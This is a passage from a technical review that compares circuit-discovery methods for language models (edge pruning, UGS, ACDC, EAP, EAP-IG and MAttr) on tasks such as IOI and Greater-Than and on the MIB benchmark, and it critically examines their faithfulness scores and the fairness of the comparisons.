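The matched circuits in the headline comparison may both have been poor, though. If the full model gives one name a probability of 1 and a circuit gives each of the two names a probability of one half, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69. Bhaskar and colleagues note that ACDC did worse than this at high sparsity. In a separate experiment on the same task, ACDC's circuit at 96.6% sparsity had a divergence of 0.92. If the ACDC circuit in the headline comparison was about as poor, so was the edge-pruning circuit with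 390 edges. The comparison would then show that edge pruning needs fewer edges for a given quality, but not that 390 edges are enough for IOI.

On Greater-Than, EAP's performance declined less than ACDC's as circuits got smaller, and was still fairly good at 99.5% sparsity. ACDC's usual advantage over EAP evidently depends on the task and circuit size.

### Where the lead is small

On the single-template version of IOI and on gendered pronouns, the three methods had similar divergences at low sparsity, and edge pruning was slightly ahead at high sparsity. Its circuits had the best task scores on all four tasks. But when Bhaskar and colleagues measured accuracy instead of logit difference on the pronoun task, edge pruning did only about as well as the others.

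The edge pruning paper suggests that these two tasks are simple enough, with one template or a choice between two words, that testing edges one at a time or estimating their effects linearly works well. This seems plausible for IOI, where the two versions differ only in the variety of sentences. It fits Greater-Than less well, because edge pruning had a large lead there even though the task has only five templates and 100 possible answers. Nobody has tested the explanation directly, for example by adding templates a few at a time.

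Edge pruning can also perform poorly at extreme sparsity. Pruning 99.79% of the model's edges left a pronoun circuit of about 70 edges, which chose the right pronoun in only 55% of cases, barely more than chance.

### The effect of more training examples

Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the search on IOI with larger training sets to see whether the methods benefit from more data. They kept the sparsity at about 96.6%, which leaves about 1,100 edges. The table gives the KL divergence.

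| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 0.88 | too slow to run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 3.66 | 3.78 |
| Edge pruning | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

If the full model were certain of its answer, a divergence of 0.25 would mean that the circuit typically gives that answer a probability of 78%. ACDC's divergence of 0.92 would mean 40%, and EAP's 3.47 would mean 3%.

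The choice of method mattered far more than the amount of data. With 200 examples, edge pruning's divergence was 73% lower than ACDC's, and using 500 times as many examples reduced it by only another 0.05. EAP got slightly worse with the larger dataset. More examples average out the noise in EAP's scores, but they don't correct the error from assuming that effects are linear.

Edge pruning trained for 3,000 steps in every case, with 32 prompts per step, so it used each example 480 times in the 200-example dataset but most examples only once in the 100,000-example dataset. *PAHQ* (2025), which presents a way to speed up ACDC with lower numerical precision, argues that a fixed number of steps doesn't show how edge pruning would behave if trained to convergence on a larger dataset. It leaves edge pruning out of its main comparison partly for this reason.

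The objection is fair about running time. For accuracy, the fixed number of steps is more of an advantage, because only the variety of the prompts changes between runs, so the improvement from 0.25 to 0.20 can't come from extra training. Longer training on the large dataset might improve the result further.

### The two Tracr circuits

Bhaskar and colleagues also ran edge pruning on the two compiled programs from the 2023 comparison, the running fraction and the list reversal. It recovered both circuits with no missing or extra edges. Masking individual edges therefore avoids the extra edges that had lowered node SP's scores on these models.

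ACDC had also recovered both circuits perfectly, so the result doesn't show that edge pruning is better. Both studies used zero ablation. ACDC had done far worse with counterfactual ablation, and this result is little evidence of how edge pruning would do there.

The two programs also needed different settings. Bhaskar and colleagues trained for 720 steps on the running fraction. On the reversal, they found it hard to set the learning rate of the sparsity penalty because training easily removed too few or too many edges, and they solved this by training for 6,000 steps. Someone who didn't know the true circuit would have to judge from the loss when to stop removing edges. This is probably easy in a compiled model, where losing any true edge breaks the program, but would be harder in a language model, where quality declines gradually.

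### UGS against hard-concrete masks, ACDC and EAP

Li and Janson compared four search methods on IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small: UGS, ACDC, EAP and their hard-concrete baseline, HardConcrete Gradient Sampling. The baseline is a useful comparison because it differs from UGS mainly in how it samples masks and estimates gradients.

Li and Janson ran the comparison under four kinds of ablation: mean, optimal, counterfactual, and what they call resample ablation, which takes the replacement from an unrelated random prompt. Resample ablation is harsher than counterfactual ablation when prompts have different sentence structures, because the random prompt then differs in nearly every word, not only the names.

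UGS had the lowest KL divergence at every circuit size, on both tasks and under all four ablations. Li and Janson highlight the results for IOI with counterfactual ablation, where UGS found a circuit with 385 edges and a divergence of 0.220. The best ACDC circuit of similar size had a divergence of about 0.42, and ACDC needed about 800 edges to match 0.220.

UGS's lead over hard-concrete masks can't come from joint training or from masking edges, since both methods do both. One likely cause is that many hard-concrete masks still didn't clearly keep or remove their edges at the end of training, whereas almost all UGS masks did. Edge pruning also uses hard-concrete masks, but it adds masks on nodes and a sparsity target that rises during training, so it may not share the weakness of Li and Janson's baseline.

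The two papers' results are not directly comparable, because ACDC, which both tested, did much better in Li and Janson's experiment than in Bhaskar and colleagues'. It had a divergence of about 0.22 with 800 edges in the former and 0.92 with about 1,100 edges in the latter. IOI was evidently much easier to reproduce in Li and Janson's set-up, perhaps because of the choice of prompts. This difference may explain why UGS appears to need only a third as many edges as edge pruning, with a divergence of 0.220 at 385 edges compared with 0.25 at about 1,100.

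Edge pruning looks at least as good as UGS when each is compared with ACDC. For the same faithfulness, ACDC needed 2.65 times as many edges as edge pruning and about 2.1 times as many as UGS. This comparison is rough because the ratios come from circuits of different quality and depend on how well each team ran ACDC. Ranking the two mask methods would require running both on the same prompts.

### Separating the search from the learned ablation values

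Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation in the same paper as UGS, so part of the improvement comes from the search and part from the replacement values. Their results on IOI separate the two effects fairly cleanly.

| What changes | What stays the same | Circuit size | Reduction in KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC → UGS | counterfactual ablation | about 385 edges | 48% |
| Counterfactual → optimal ablation | UGS | 1,000 edges | 32% |
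| Mean → optimal ablation | UGS | 1,000 edges | 62% |
| Random-prompt → optimal ablation | UGS | 1,000 edges | 88% |

The first row shows the gain from the search. The other rows show the effect of changing the replacement values and rerunning UGS to find the best circuit under each ablation. Li and Janson report that the gains from optimal ablation are even larger for smaller circuits.

A gain from better search means a better circuit under a fixed test, whereas a gain from a different ablation comes from changing the test itself. Li and Janson prove that, for a given component, the best constant does no more damage than any other replacement that carries no information about the prompt. Mean activations and activations from random prompts are replacements of this kind, so optimal ablation should beat them for any fixed circuit if training finds good constants, and only the size of the gain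 is new information.

The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, because the replacement values depend on the prompt. The altered prompt shares most of its words with the original and may still carry useful information. The 32% reduction is therefore more surprising. Li and Janson explain it by distinguishing two effects of ablation. It deletes information, and it can also give later components misleading information. If ablated heads carry activations from a sentence about Charlie and David, for example, later components receive evidence for the wrong names. A well-chosen constant avoids most of this second effect.

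The learned constants in optimal ablation also complicate the comparison of search methods. ACDC and EAP can't tune these constants during their search, so Li and Janson took the circuits they found with counterfactual ablation and scored them with optimal ablation. They discarded UGS's learned constants and trained new ones for every circuit, using the same number of batches for each method. This scores the finished circuits fairly, but only UGS had searched for circuits that work well under optimal ablation. The result for counterfactual ablation is therefore better evidence of how well the methods search.

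Mueller and colleagues later avoided the problem in MIB, which also includes UGS, by tuning one vector per component before the search starts, so that any method can use these vectors. However, the best vector when one component is missing may not be the best when most of the model's edges are missing.

The choice of ablation also affects how hand-found circuits compare with those found by search. Under the three ablations other than optimal ablation, search found circuits with fewer edges than the hand-found ones and with divergences 84% to 85% lower on IOI and 70% to 84% lower on Greater-Than. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size as the hand-found ones had divergences only 29% lower on IOI and 42% lower on Greater-Than. Li and Janson take this smaller gap as evidence for optimal ablation, since the researchers who chose the hand-found circuits understood the model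 in detail and probably included the important components.

That argument has some merit, but constants tuned separately for each circuit might also help a bad circuit more than a good one. This would shrink the differences between circuits whether or not the hand-found ones are right. Either way, much of the advantage that learned masks have over hand-found circuits depends on how one ablates the edges outside the circuit.

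### Reruns by other researchers

In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) compared their own method, which masks blocks, heads and single neurons, with edge pruning and EAP on GPT-2 small. They had no stake in edge pruning's success, so their results are a useful check. They tested the methods on IOI (with 30 templates), gendered pronouns and Greater-Than. Their task score for Greater-Than ignores years within ten of the starting year.

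| Task | Method | Sparsity | KL divergence | Task score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | EAP | 96.74% | 2.447 | −0.181 | 0% |
| IOI | Edge pruning | 94.77% | 0.169 | 3.618 | 95.2% |
| Gendered pronouns | EAP | 93.74% | 0.148 | 2.564 | 90.3% |
| Gendered pronouns | Edge pruning | 98.88% | 0.070 | 3.983 | 98.8% |
| Greater-Than | EAP | 95.95% | 0.086 | 0.374 | 97.1% |
| Greater-Than | Edge pruning | 98.75% | 0.044 | 0.395 | 97.0% |

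The sparsities are similar but not equal, and which method this favours depends on the task. On gendered pronouns, edge pruning kept less than a fifth as many edges as EAP, with half the divergence. On Greater-Than, it kept less than a third as many edges, with about half the divergence. The rerun supports edge pruning on both tasks, and its lead on pronouns looks larger than in the original paper. On Greater-Than, though, the two methods have almost identical accuracy, so the benefit is a smaller circuit rather than better answers.

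On IOI, edge pruning kept 1.6 times as many edges as EAP, which makes the comparison less fair. But the extra edges can hardly explain why edge pruning's divergence was 14 times lower than EAP's, since in the original paper it was only 0.25 at 96.6% sparsity.

EAP's accuracy of 0% on IOI is strange, because a circuit that had lost all information about the names should pick the right one about half of the time. Instead, EAP's circuit gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit on every test prompt, with an average logit difference of −0.181. The circuit may have kept edges that favour the repeated name and lost those that suppress it, but an error in the set-up could also explain this. It would be unwise to treat this row as typical of EAP.

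The rerun is also less independent than it appears. Haider and colleagues report running times for edge pruning and EAP that match those of Bhaskar and colleagues to the second, so they probably copied at least these numbers. They also use largely the same tasks and training set sizes as Bhaskar and colleagues.

Haider and colleagues point out that counting edges can make a circuit seem more localised than it is. Edge pruning's IOI circuit leaves out about 95% of the edges but still uses 82 of the 144 heads and all 12 MLPs. EAP's circuit uses 116 heads, while the one Wang and colleagues found by hand has 26. Haider and colleagues' own method removed half of the MLPs and three-quarters of the heads on IOI, and its circuit was right on 95.8% of the test prompts, slightly more than edge pruning's.

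*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses edge pruning as a baseline alongside ACDC and EAP-IG, and trains it on a larger set of 13,000 IOI examples with several sparsity targets and three random seeds. It leaves edge pruning out of its Docstring tests because the published edge pruning code doesn't support models without MLPs. Docstring is one of the three hand-found circuits from 2023, so this omission makes it harder to connect the newer results with the older ones.

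### How the teams treated the baselines

Apart from varying the settings that control circuit size, the papers report little tuning of the baselines.

| Study | Baselines | Reported tuning | EAP-IG included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhaskar and colleagues | ACDC, EAP | a few pilot runs for edge pruning, none for the baselines | no |
| Li and Janson | ACDC, EAP, hard-concrete masks | learning rates from 0.01 to 0.15 for both mask methods | no |
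| Haider and colleagues | EAP, edge pruning, DiscoGP | penalty weight of their own method, none for the baselines | no |

Edge pruning wasn't heavily tuned. Bhaskar and colleagues chose its node sparsity target from a few pilot runs and expect that a systematic search over settings would improve the results. But they adjusted the method for each task, and it has more settings to adjust than its competitors.

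*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that ACDC's circuits also depend on the order in which it tests edges, even when the threshold is fixed. Trying several orders and keeping the best circuit could strengthen this baseline, but it would multiply the running time of an already slow method.

Li and Janson define EAP's score as an estimate of how much ablating an edge raises their loss, the KL divergence from the full model. Taken literally, this definition would give every edge a score of zero. They may have used another metric in practice, but their method's lead over EAP is still weak evidence that it is better.

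The edge pruning paper's omission of other mask methods is also hard to justify. Bhaskar and colleagues left them out on the grounds that Conmy and colleagues had found them much worse than ACDC, but that comparison gave mixed results for node SP. A comparison with edge SP would have shown how much edge pruning gains from its node masks and sparsity target.

The most serious gap in the comparison is the absence of EAP-IG. Bhaskar and colleagues cite the paper in which Hanna and colleagues introduced it, but only as concurrent work on how to evaluate circuits. On the InterpBench models, EAP-IG did much better than EAP and about as well as ACDC and edge SP, so a large lead over EAP can't establish that learned masks beat attribution methods in general.

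EAP-IG might not have closed the gap either. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares it with ACDC on five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits kept 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's circuits with the same number of edges kept only 2% to 15%. EAP-IG needed considerably more edges to be equally faithful. These results come from a different task and different models, but they suggest that very small circuits are hard to find by attribution, even with averaged gradients.

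### Training and scoring on the same quantity

Edge pruning and UGS both train their masks to lower the KL divergence from the full model, and both papers use that divergence as their main score. Critics can object that the methods win because they optimise the same measure used to judge them.

The objection applies most strongly to the comparison with EAP, which is at a disadvantage because it has to rank edges by a metric other than KL divergence. ACDC also uses KL divergence to decide which edges to remove, so it has the same objective but a weaker search. Hard-concrete masks have the same training loss as UGS.

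Haider and colleagues' results show how much the training loss can matter. Their method's loss includes the KL divergence but also rewards a large logit difference between the correct and incorrect answers. On IOI, its circuit had a logit difference of 5.012 and a KL divergence of 0.466 at 93.73% sparsity, while edge pruning's circuit had 3.618 and 0.169 at 94.77%. On gendered pronouns, their method again had the higher logit difference and edge pruning the lower divergence. On these two tasks, each method did best on the quantity its loss emphasises, but on Greater-Than edge pruning was slightly better on both.

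Edge pruning's masks do not merely memorise the training data. The method was trained on 200 IOI prompts and kept its lead on 36,084 held-out ones. Training on 100,000 examples reduced its divergence only to 0.20, so overfitting to the 200 prompts can explain little of the result. However, the test prompts come from the same 30 templates and use the same kind of ablation, so the results don't show whether the circuit would work on new sentence structures or with different replacement values.

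Bhaskar and colleagues also compared the circuits on metrics that weren't used in training. Edge pruning's circuits agreed with the full model's top answer more often than the other methods' circuits did on both versions of IOI and on the pronoun task, and their ranking of the possible years on Greater-Than was closer to the full model's. These results rule out a purely numerical advantage, but all of these metrics are computed from the same output distribution as the divergence, so a circuit with very low divergence will do well on them almost automatically.

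The harder version of the objection is that a mask may select edges that reproduce the model's output by a different mechanism from the model's own. Testing on held-out data can't rule this out, because such a circuit could generalise perfectly well. The Tracr results are more relevant because the correct edges are known. Edge pruning found exactly those edges by minimising a loss, which shows that optimising for behaviour can lead to the true circuit. But the two compiled programs are small and offer few alternative routes to the same output, while the objection concerns models that have many.

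Evidence from GPT-2 small is mixed. Bhaskar and colleagues compared the components in their circuits with the hand-found circuits for IOI and Greater-Than. Edge pruning's area under the ROC curve was slightly higher than ACDC's on IOI and slightly lower on Greater-Than. These are the two tasks on which edge pruning was far more faithful, as measured by KL divergence, but it wasn't clearly better at finding the known components. They argue that hand-found circuits aren't necessarily optimal, because researchers tested one ablation at a time. This is a reasonable defence, but it leaves KL divergence as the main evidence for edge pruning on real language models.

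Another check measured the divergence caused by removing each edge of a found circuit, once from the full model and once from the circuit. On all four tasks, edges that were important to the full model were also important to the circuit, and the relationship between the two divergences was almost linear. Some other edges mattered slightly to the circuit and not at all to the full model, perhaps because the full model has backups that the circuit lacks. This result makes it less likely that the circuits rely mainly on edges the model doesn't use. But the check covers only edges in the circuit, so it can't reveal important edges that edge pruning left out.

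The divergence only loosely constrains which edges the method chooses. When Bhaskar and colleagues ran edge pruning with 12 random seeds on IOI, Greater-Than and gendered pronouns, sparsity and divergence barely changed, but the edges varied. For most pairs of circuits, the edges found in both made up 50% to 70% of the edges found in at least one. If the two circuits are the same size, each shares between 67% and 82% of its edges with the other, so up to a third of a circuit's edges can depend on the seed.

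*All Circuits Lead to Rome* finds that EAP's circuits on IOI also change when task-irrelevant details of the prompts change, so this instability isn't a reason to prefer the older methods. Repeating Conmy and colleagues' shuffled-weights experiment with edge pruning and UGS would test the objection more directly, by measuring how well each method can imitate the original model using a network that can't do the task.

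## The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Edge pruning and UGS did well in tests that their inventors ran on GPT-2 small, but those tests did not include EAP-IG. Mueller and colleagues partly filled this gap in MIB's circuit track, where they compared UGS with both variants of EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, the newer Qwen-2.5 and a small model with a known circuit. UGS is the only learned-mask method among their baselines, which include neither ACDC nor edge pruning. If the team had a stake in the outcome, it was in attribution, since several members had helped develop EAP-IG and the inventors of UGS, Li and Janson, were not on the team.

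The team released a preprint in April 2025 and published the final version that July at ICML, a machine learning conference. Many of the attribution methods' scores differ between the two versions, but the UGS scores barely changed. The figures below come from the conference version unless the preprint is named.

### Tasks, models and prompt pairs

The track has four tasks. Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic because other researchers had studied them extensively, and chose two multiple-choice tasks because these were less extensively studied. Arithmetic asks for sums and differences of numbers with up to two digits. The simpler multiple-choice task states the answer in the prompt ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), so the model only has to pick the right letter out of four. The harder one, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), asks school science questions, such as how a tiger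 gets its stripes, and has an easy and a challenging part.

| Task | Language models tested | Training prompts | Prompts in each test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1 | 34,400 sums, 17,400 differences | 1,000 of each |
| Multiple choice | Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 | 110 | 50 |
| ARC, easy | Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 | 2,251 | 1,188 |
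| ARC, challenge | Llama-3.1 | 1,119 | 586 |

The models range from GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, to Llama-3.1, with 8 billion. The benchmark uses eleven combinations of task and model and leaves out the unsuitable ones. GPT-2 small, for example, completes 92% of the IOI prompts correctly but only 6% of the multiple-choice ones, so there is little point in looking for a multiple-choice circuit in it. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 are left out of arithmetic because they split numbers into digits, so their answers often take more than one token.

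Each task has a public test set, which anyone can use to try out a method, and a private one, which only the benchmark's server uses. For IOI, the training, validation and two test sets have separate sentence templates, names, objects and places. This separation is stricter than in the edge pruning experiments, which reused the training templates. The multiple-choice task has only 50 test prompts, so a few unusual questions can shift a score noticeably.

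Every prompt has a fixed counterfactual partner, so that all methods use the same ablation. In arithmetic, "The sum of 27 and 64 is" might be paired with "The sum of 42 and 29 is". In the multiple-choice tasks, the partner changes the order of the answers or their letters. For IOI, the dataset contains eight kinds of partner, including the one with Bob used as the example in the first section. However, the conference version specifies a different one for the circuit track, in which the two people swap roles in the second clause, so that "John gave a drink to" becomes "Mary gave a drink to" and the right answer changes from "Mary" to "John".

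This choice changes the meaning of the faithfulness score f. With Bob as the giver, the empty circuit gives the two names similar logits. With the roles swapped, it favors "John" about as strongly as the full model favors "Mary". If the full model's logit difference is 3, the empty circuit's is about −3, and a circuit that gives the names equal logits has f = (0 + 3)/(3 + 3) = 0.5. An f of 0 then means that the circuit strongly favors the answer to the other prompt.

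### How the baselines produce circuits

Every baseline scores each edge or node, and the benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes from the highest-scoring ones. It requires an unbroken path from input to output only for one method, which works badly without that requirement. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) later tried other ways of selecting the edges.

UGS scores each edge by θ, the trained probability that the edge belongs in the circuit. Mueller and colleagues tried six penalties between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁷, chose 10⁻³ on validation prompts, and kept Li and Janson's other settings. They then took circuits of all ten sizes from a ranking trained under that one penalty. UGS needs too much memory for Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, so it has results for three of the eleven model-task combinations: IOI on GPT-2 small, and IOI and multiple choice on Qwen-2.5. Exact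 edge activation patching was too slow for the larger models, so it has results for the same three.

The attribution methods estimate effects on the logit difference. EAP-IG averages its gradients over five steps. The other baselines are attribution on single neurons instead of edges, EAP with mean or optimal ablation, and information flow routes. Information flow routes keeps an edge if the sender's output closely resembles the receiver's input, and it ablates nothing during the search.

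### UGS against attribution

The table gives both scores for the three combinations, with the preprint's value in brackets where it was different. For CMD, lower is better.

| Method | CMD: IOI, GPT-2 | CMD: IOI, Qwen | CMD: multiple choice, Qwen | CPR: IOI, GPT-2 | CPR: IOI, Qwen | CPR: multiple choice, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGS | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.97 (0.96) | 0.98 | 1.17 (1.18) |
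| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 (0.16) | 0.07 (0.08) | 1.20 | 0.26 (0.27) | 0.85 (0.75) |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 (0.03) | 0.08 (0.14) | 1.85 (2.01) | 1.63 (1.91) | 1.16 (1.09) |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 (0.04) | 1.82 | 1.63 (1.58) | 0.77 (0.78) |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 (0.56) | 2.30 (2.28) | 1.21 (1.19) | 0.85 (0.92) |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

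On IOI in GPT-2 small, UGS, EAP and both variants of EAP-IG all have a CMD of 0.03. Li and Janson had found that UGS clearly outperformed EAP on this task and model, but they measured this on circuits of at most a few thousand edges. MIB gives such circuits very little weight. f at 50% of the edges counts for 40% of the score and f at 20% for another 20%, while all the circuits with 2% of the edges (about 640) or fewer count for 3.4% together. A method whose circuits recovered nothing up to 2% and matched the model perfectly at every larger size would also have a CMD of 0.03. The UGS circuit that Li and Janson highlight has fewer than 2% of the edges.

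The methods differ more on Qwen-2.5. On IOI, UGS is far ahead of EAP on both metrics and almost level with EAP-IG on CMD. EAP's CPR of 0.26 is no better than that of a random ranking, although its CMD of 0.15 is respectable. CPR depends on the sign of each edge's score and CMD only on its size, so EAP seems to identify many of the important edges but not which of them help. Averaging the gradients, as both variants of EAP-IG do, fixes this and raises CPR to 1.63.

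UGS does worst on CMD and best on CPR in multiple choice. Its CMD of 0.20 is nearly three times that of EAP and four times that of EAP-IG on activations. Its CPR of 1.17 is the highest in the column, but its lead over EAP-IG on inputs shrank from 0.09 in the preprint to 0.01 in the conference version, which is too small to be meaningful on 50 prompts.

UGS has an average CMD of 0.09 over the three combinations, compared with 0.08 for EAP, 0.04 for EAP-IG on inputs and 0.03 for EAP-IG on activations. Mueller and colleagues write in their abstract that attribution and mask optimisation perform best. For masks, that claim is based on one method, evaluated on three of the eleven combinations and the known-circuit model. The results show that UGS is competitive on IOI, including in a model it was not developed on, but they give no reason to prefer it to EAP-IG.

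The IOI results largely hold on the private test set. UGS has a CMD of 0.04 and a CPR of 0.97 on GPT-2 small, and a CMD of 0.02 and a CPR of 1.00 on Qwen-2.5. Every test set uses new templates and names, so the UGS masks evidently did not depend on their training sentences.

For multiple choice, the private tables seem to contain two misprints. UGS's CMD of 0.19 is in the column for Gemma-2, a model on which UGS could not run. The CPR scores for EAP-IG on inputs also seem to be in the wrong columns. They are listed as 1.61 on Qwen-2.5, 1.05 on Gemma-2 and 0.95 on Llama-3.1, compared with 1.16, 1.64 and 1.05 on the public set. If the first two belong one column to the right, they nearly match the public scores, and the remaining 0.95 would be Qwen-2.5's. A misprint is more likely than a real change because the other attribution methods' scores barely differ between the two sets. With the scores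 corrected, UGS's 1.17 would be the highest on Qwen-2.5, by a wider margin than on the public set, whereas the table as printed puts it well behind EAP-IG on inputs.

### Why a mask trained to match the model scores near 1 on CPR

UGS's CPR on IOI is about half that of EAP-IG because of how UGS is trained. It minimises the KL divergence from the full model, so favouring "Mary" too strongly is as much of an error as favouring her too weakly. If training succeeds at every circuit size, f is 1 everywhere and the area under it is also 1. EAP-IG's signed ranking puts harmful edges last, which pushes f above 1. Mueller and colleagues find UGS's weaker CPR unsurprising for this reason.

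The two scores can be taken apart further for UGS than for the attribution methods. EAP has positive and negative scores, so its circuits for CPR and for CMD contain different edges. UGS's θ is a probability and never negative, so both scores describe the same circuits. Let A be the area by which the faithfulness curve rises above 1 and B the area by which it falls short. Then

CPR = 1 + A − B and CMD = A + B,

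which gives A = (CPR + CMD − 1)/2 and B = (CMD − CPR + 1)/2. On IOI in GPT-2 small, A is 0 and B is 0.03: the circuits never noticeably outperform the model, and fall slightly short. On multiple choice, A is about 0.185 and B about 0.015. Nearly all of UGS's error there is overshoot. Its best CPR and its worst CMD are thus the same result seen from two sides, and it would be wrong to count the CPR as a success for a method whose aim is to match the model.

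It is less clear why a mask trained to match the model overshoots at all. Training a mask for every edge on 110 prompts risks overfitting, but an overfitted circuit would be more likely to do worse than the full model on new prompts, not better. One possibility is that the KL divergence changes very little when the probability of an already near-certain answer changes. Suppose the full model gives the right letter a probability of 99% and one other letter the remaining 1%, while a circuit gives them 99.8% and 0.2%. The divergence is only 0.008, but the logit difference rises from 4.6 to 6.2. If the empty circuit's logit difference is −4.6, f is 1.18.

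Circuit size may also matter. The scores depend mostly on circuits with 20% and 50% of the edges, whereas UGS is trained to find a small set and discard the rest. A large circuit has to bring back some of the discarded edges according to their ranking, which the loss does little to determine. Neither explanation accounts for the difference between multiple choice and IOI, where the same procedure gave almost no overshoot.

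### The model with a known circuit

Faithfulness has no fixed best or worst value in a language model, so the benchmark also includes a transformer trained to follow a simplified IOI circuit. This model has six layers with four heads each, and was trained on the benchmark's own IOI prompts using the strict training method from InterpBench. Scores for this model are AUROC over its edges, and they are identical in the preprint and the conference version.

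| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 |
| EAP, optimal ablation | 0.77 |
| UGS | 0.74 |
| EAP, counterfactual ablation | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 |
| Neuron attribution, averaged gradients | 0.62 |
| Random | 0.44 |
| Neuron attribution, single gradient | 0.30 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 |

UGS scores in the middle of a close group. A random ranking should score 0.5 on average, but the control scored 0.44, which suggests that differences of a few hundredths on this one model are not informative. The table therefore does not show whether UGS is better or worse than EAP or EAP-IG on inputs. Only EAP-IG on activations has a lead that looks large enough to take seriously, and confirming it would require testing more than one model.

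EAP does much better here than in Gupta and colleagues' comparison, where it came last. It may have done badly there because they used cross-entropy on very confident models. Mueller and colleagues used the logit difference instead, and EAP scored about as well as EAP-IG on inputs. We would expect this result if that explanation is right, but one model isn't enough to be sure.

The table also casts doubt on how informative MIB's ranking of ablations is. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP has a CMD of 0.03 with counterfactual ablation, 0.29 with mean ablation and 0.30 with optimal ablation. Mueller and colleagues expected a gap, partly because the benchmark scores circuits under counterfactual ablation. In the model with known edges, where the ablation used for testing no longer matters, mean and optimal ablation did slightly better than counterfactual ablation. Some of the gap in CMD therefore probably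 comes from using counterfactual ablation in both the search and the test. UGS used counterfactual ablation in MIB and had the same advantage.

### Exact patching below chance

Exact edge patching performs the ablation that EAP only estimates, but it does not always outperform EAP. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it has the best CMD and CPR of all the baselines. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, its CMD of 0.49 is more than three times EAP's, and in the known-circuit model it ranks edges worse than chance.

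Mueller and colleagues give two explanations. Exact patching is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, which makes its averages noisier. It also measures the effect of ablating each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of ablating many at once. They add that UGS, which does evaluate many edges together, isn't the top performer either.

Neither explanation accounts well for exact patching's below-chance AUROC of 0.28. Noise pulls AUROC towards 0.5, and a score of 0.28 requires ranking true edges below false ones fairly consistently. Judging edges one at a time can't be the whole problem, since EAP does the same and scored 0.73. There may be a sign error on this model, since reversing exact patching's ranking would give an AUROC of 0.72, in line with the other edge methods. A general sign error is unlikely, because the method's good CPR on GPT-2 small depends on correct signs. Without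 a rerun on more examples, the 0.28 is weak evidence about exact patching as a method and shouldn't count as evidence that its approximations are better.

Later work supports this caution. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) found that patching whole nodes one at a time was among their stronger baselines on MIB's tasks, and that it ranked the components much as the other strong methods did. Measuring one effect at a time evidently works, although it is harder for edges because there are many more of them.

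### The combinations without a mask

UGS couldn't run on eight of the eleven combinations, where the main options are EAP and EAP-IG. Across all eleven, the average CMD is 0.08 for EAP, 0.07 for EAP-IG on inputs and 0.09 for EAP-IG on activations, so averaging the gradients gives almost no improvement in CMD. EAP-IG on activations is best or tied for best on IOI in the three newer models, but it does worse than EAP on both ARC tasks in Llama-3.1 (0.30 and 0.37, compared with 0.11 and 0.18). Averaging helps more on CPR, where EAP-IG on inputs averages 1.56 and EAP averages 0.93.

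Attribution on single neurons usually did much worse than attribution on edges. Mueller and colleagues say this is because each node brings in all its outgoing edges, so these circuits can't be as sparse. The exceptions are on multiple choice, where neuron attribution with averaged gradients has the highest CPR for Gemma-2 (1.71) and Llama-3.1 (1.87). It has no such advantage on CMD, for which the benchmark builds different circuits, based on the absolute size of the scores. Its CMD values for the same two models are 0.29 and 0.33, compared with 0.08 and 0.09 for EAP. Information flow routes gives erratic results. On IOI in Llama-3.1, its CMD of 0.83 is worse than that of a random ranking.

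*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tested a newer attribution method, RelP, on the five tasks for Llama-3.1, the largest model in the benchmark. RelP changes the rules by which gradients pass back through parts of the transformer. Compared with the original benchmark scores, it had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two. Those scores include no mask results for Llama-3.1, so the comparison doesn't show whether RelP does better than masks on that model.

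### A mask trained for every circuit size

Arora and colleagues introduced a learned-mask method, MAttr, that addresses the main mismatch between UGS and MIB. UGS trains for one trade-off between size and faithfulness, while the benchmark asks for a ranking that works at every size. MAttr trains the ranking directly:

1. Give every component, here an edge or a node, a score, starting at 0.
2. At each training step, draw a budget k at random between 1 and one less than the number of components.
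3. Add the same constant to all scores and pass each through a sigmoid, choosing the constant so that the resulting masks add up to k.
4. Run the model with each component blended between its original and counterfactual values according to its mask.
5. Adjust the scores by gradient descent to improve the output.

If three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives a constant of about −1.1 and masks of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. A budget of 2 gives a constant of about 1.1 and masks of 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. A larger budget raises every mask without changing their order, so each circuit contains the smaller ones. The budget fixes the circuit's size, so no sparsity penalty is needed. Arora and colleagues also prove that, with plain gradient descent, the expected result of a single training step is a form of integrated gradients, so MAttr starts close to EAP-IG and moves away from it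 with further training.

The MAttr paper reports that the method's edge version ranks first on MIB's official leaderboard as of September 2026, with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The leaderboard uses the private test set, so overfitting to the public prompts can't explain the lead. On the public set, MAttr significantly outperformed every baseline the researchers tuned and ran themselves, for both nodes and edges, but those baselines did not include UGS.

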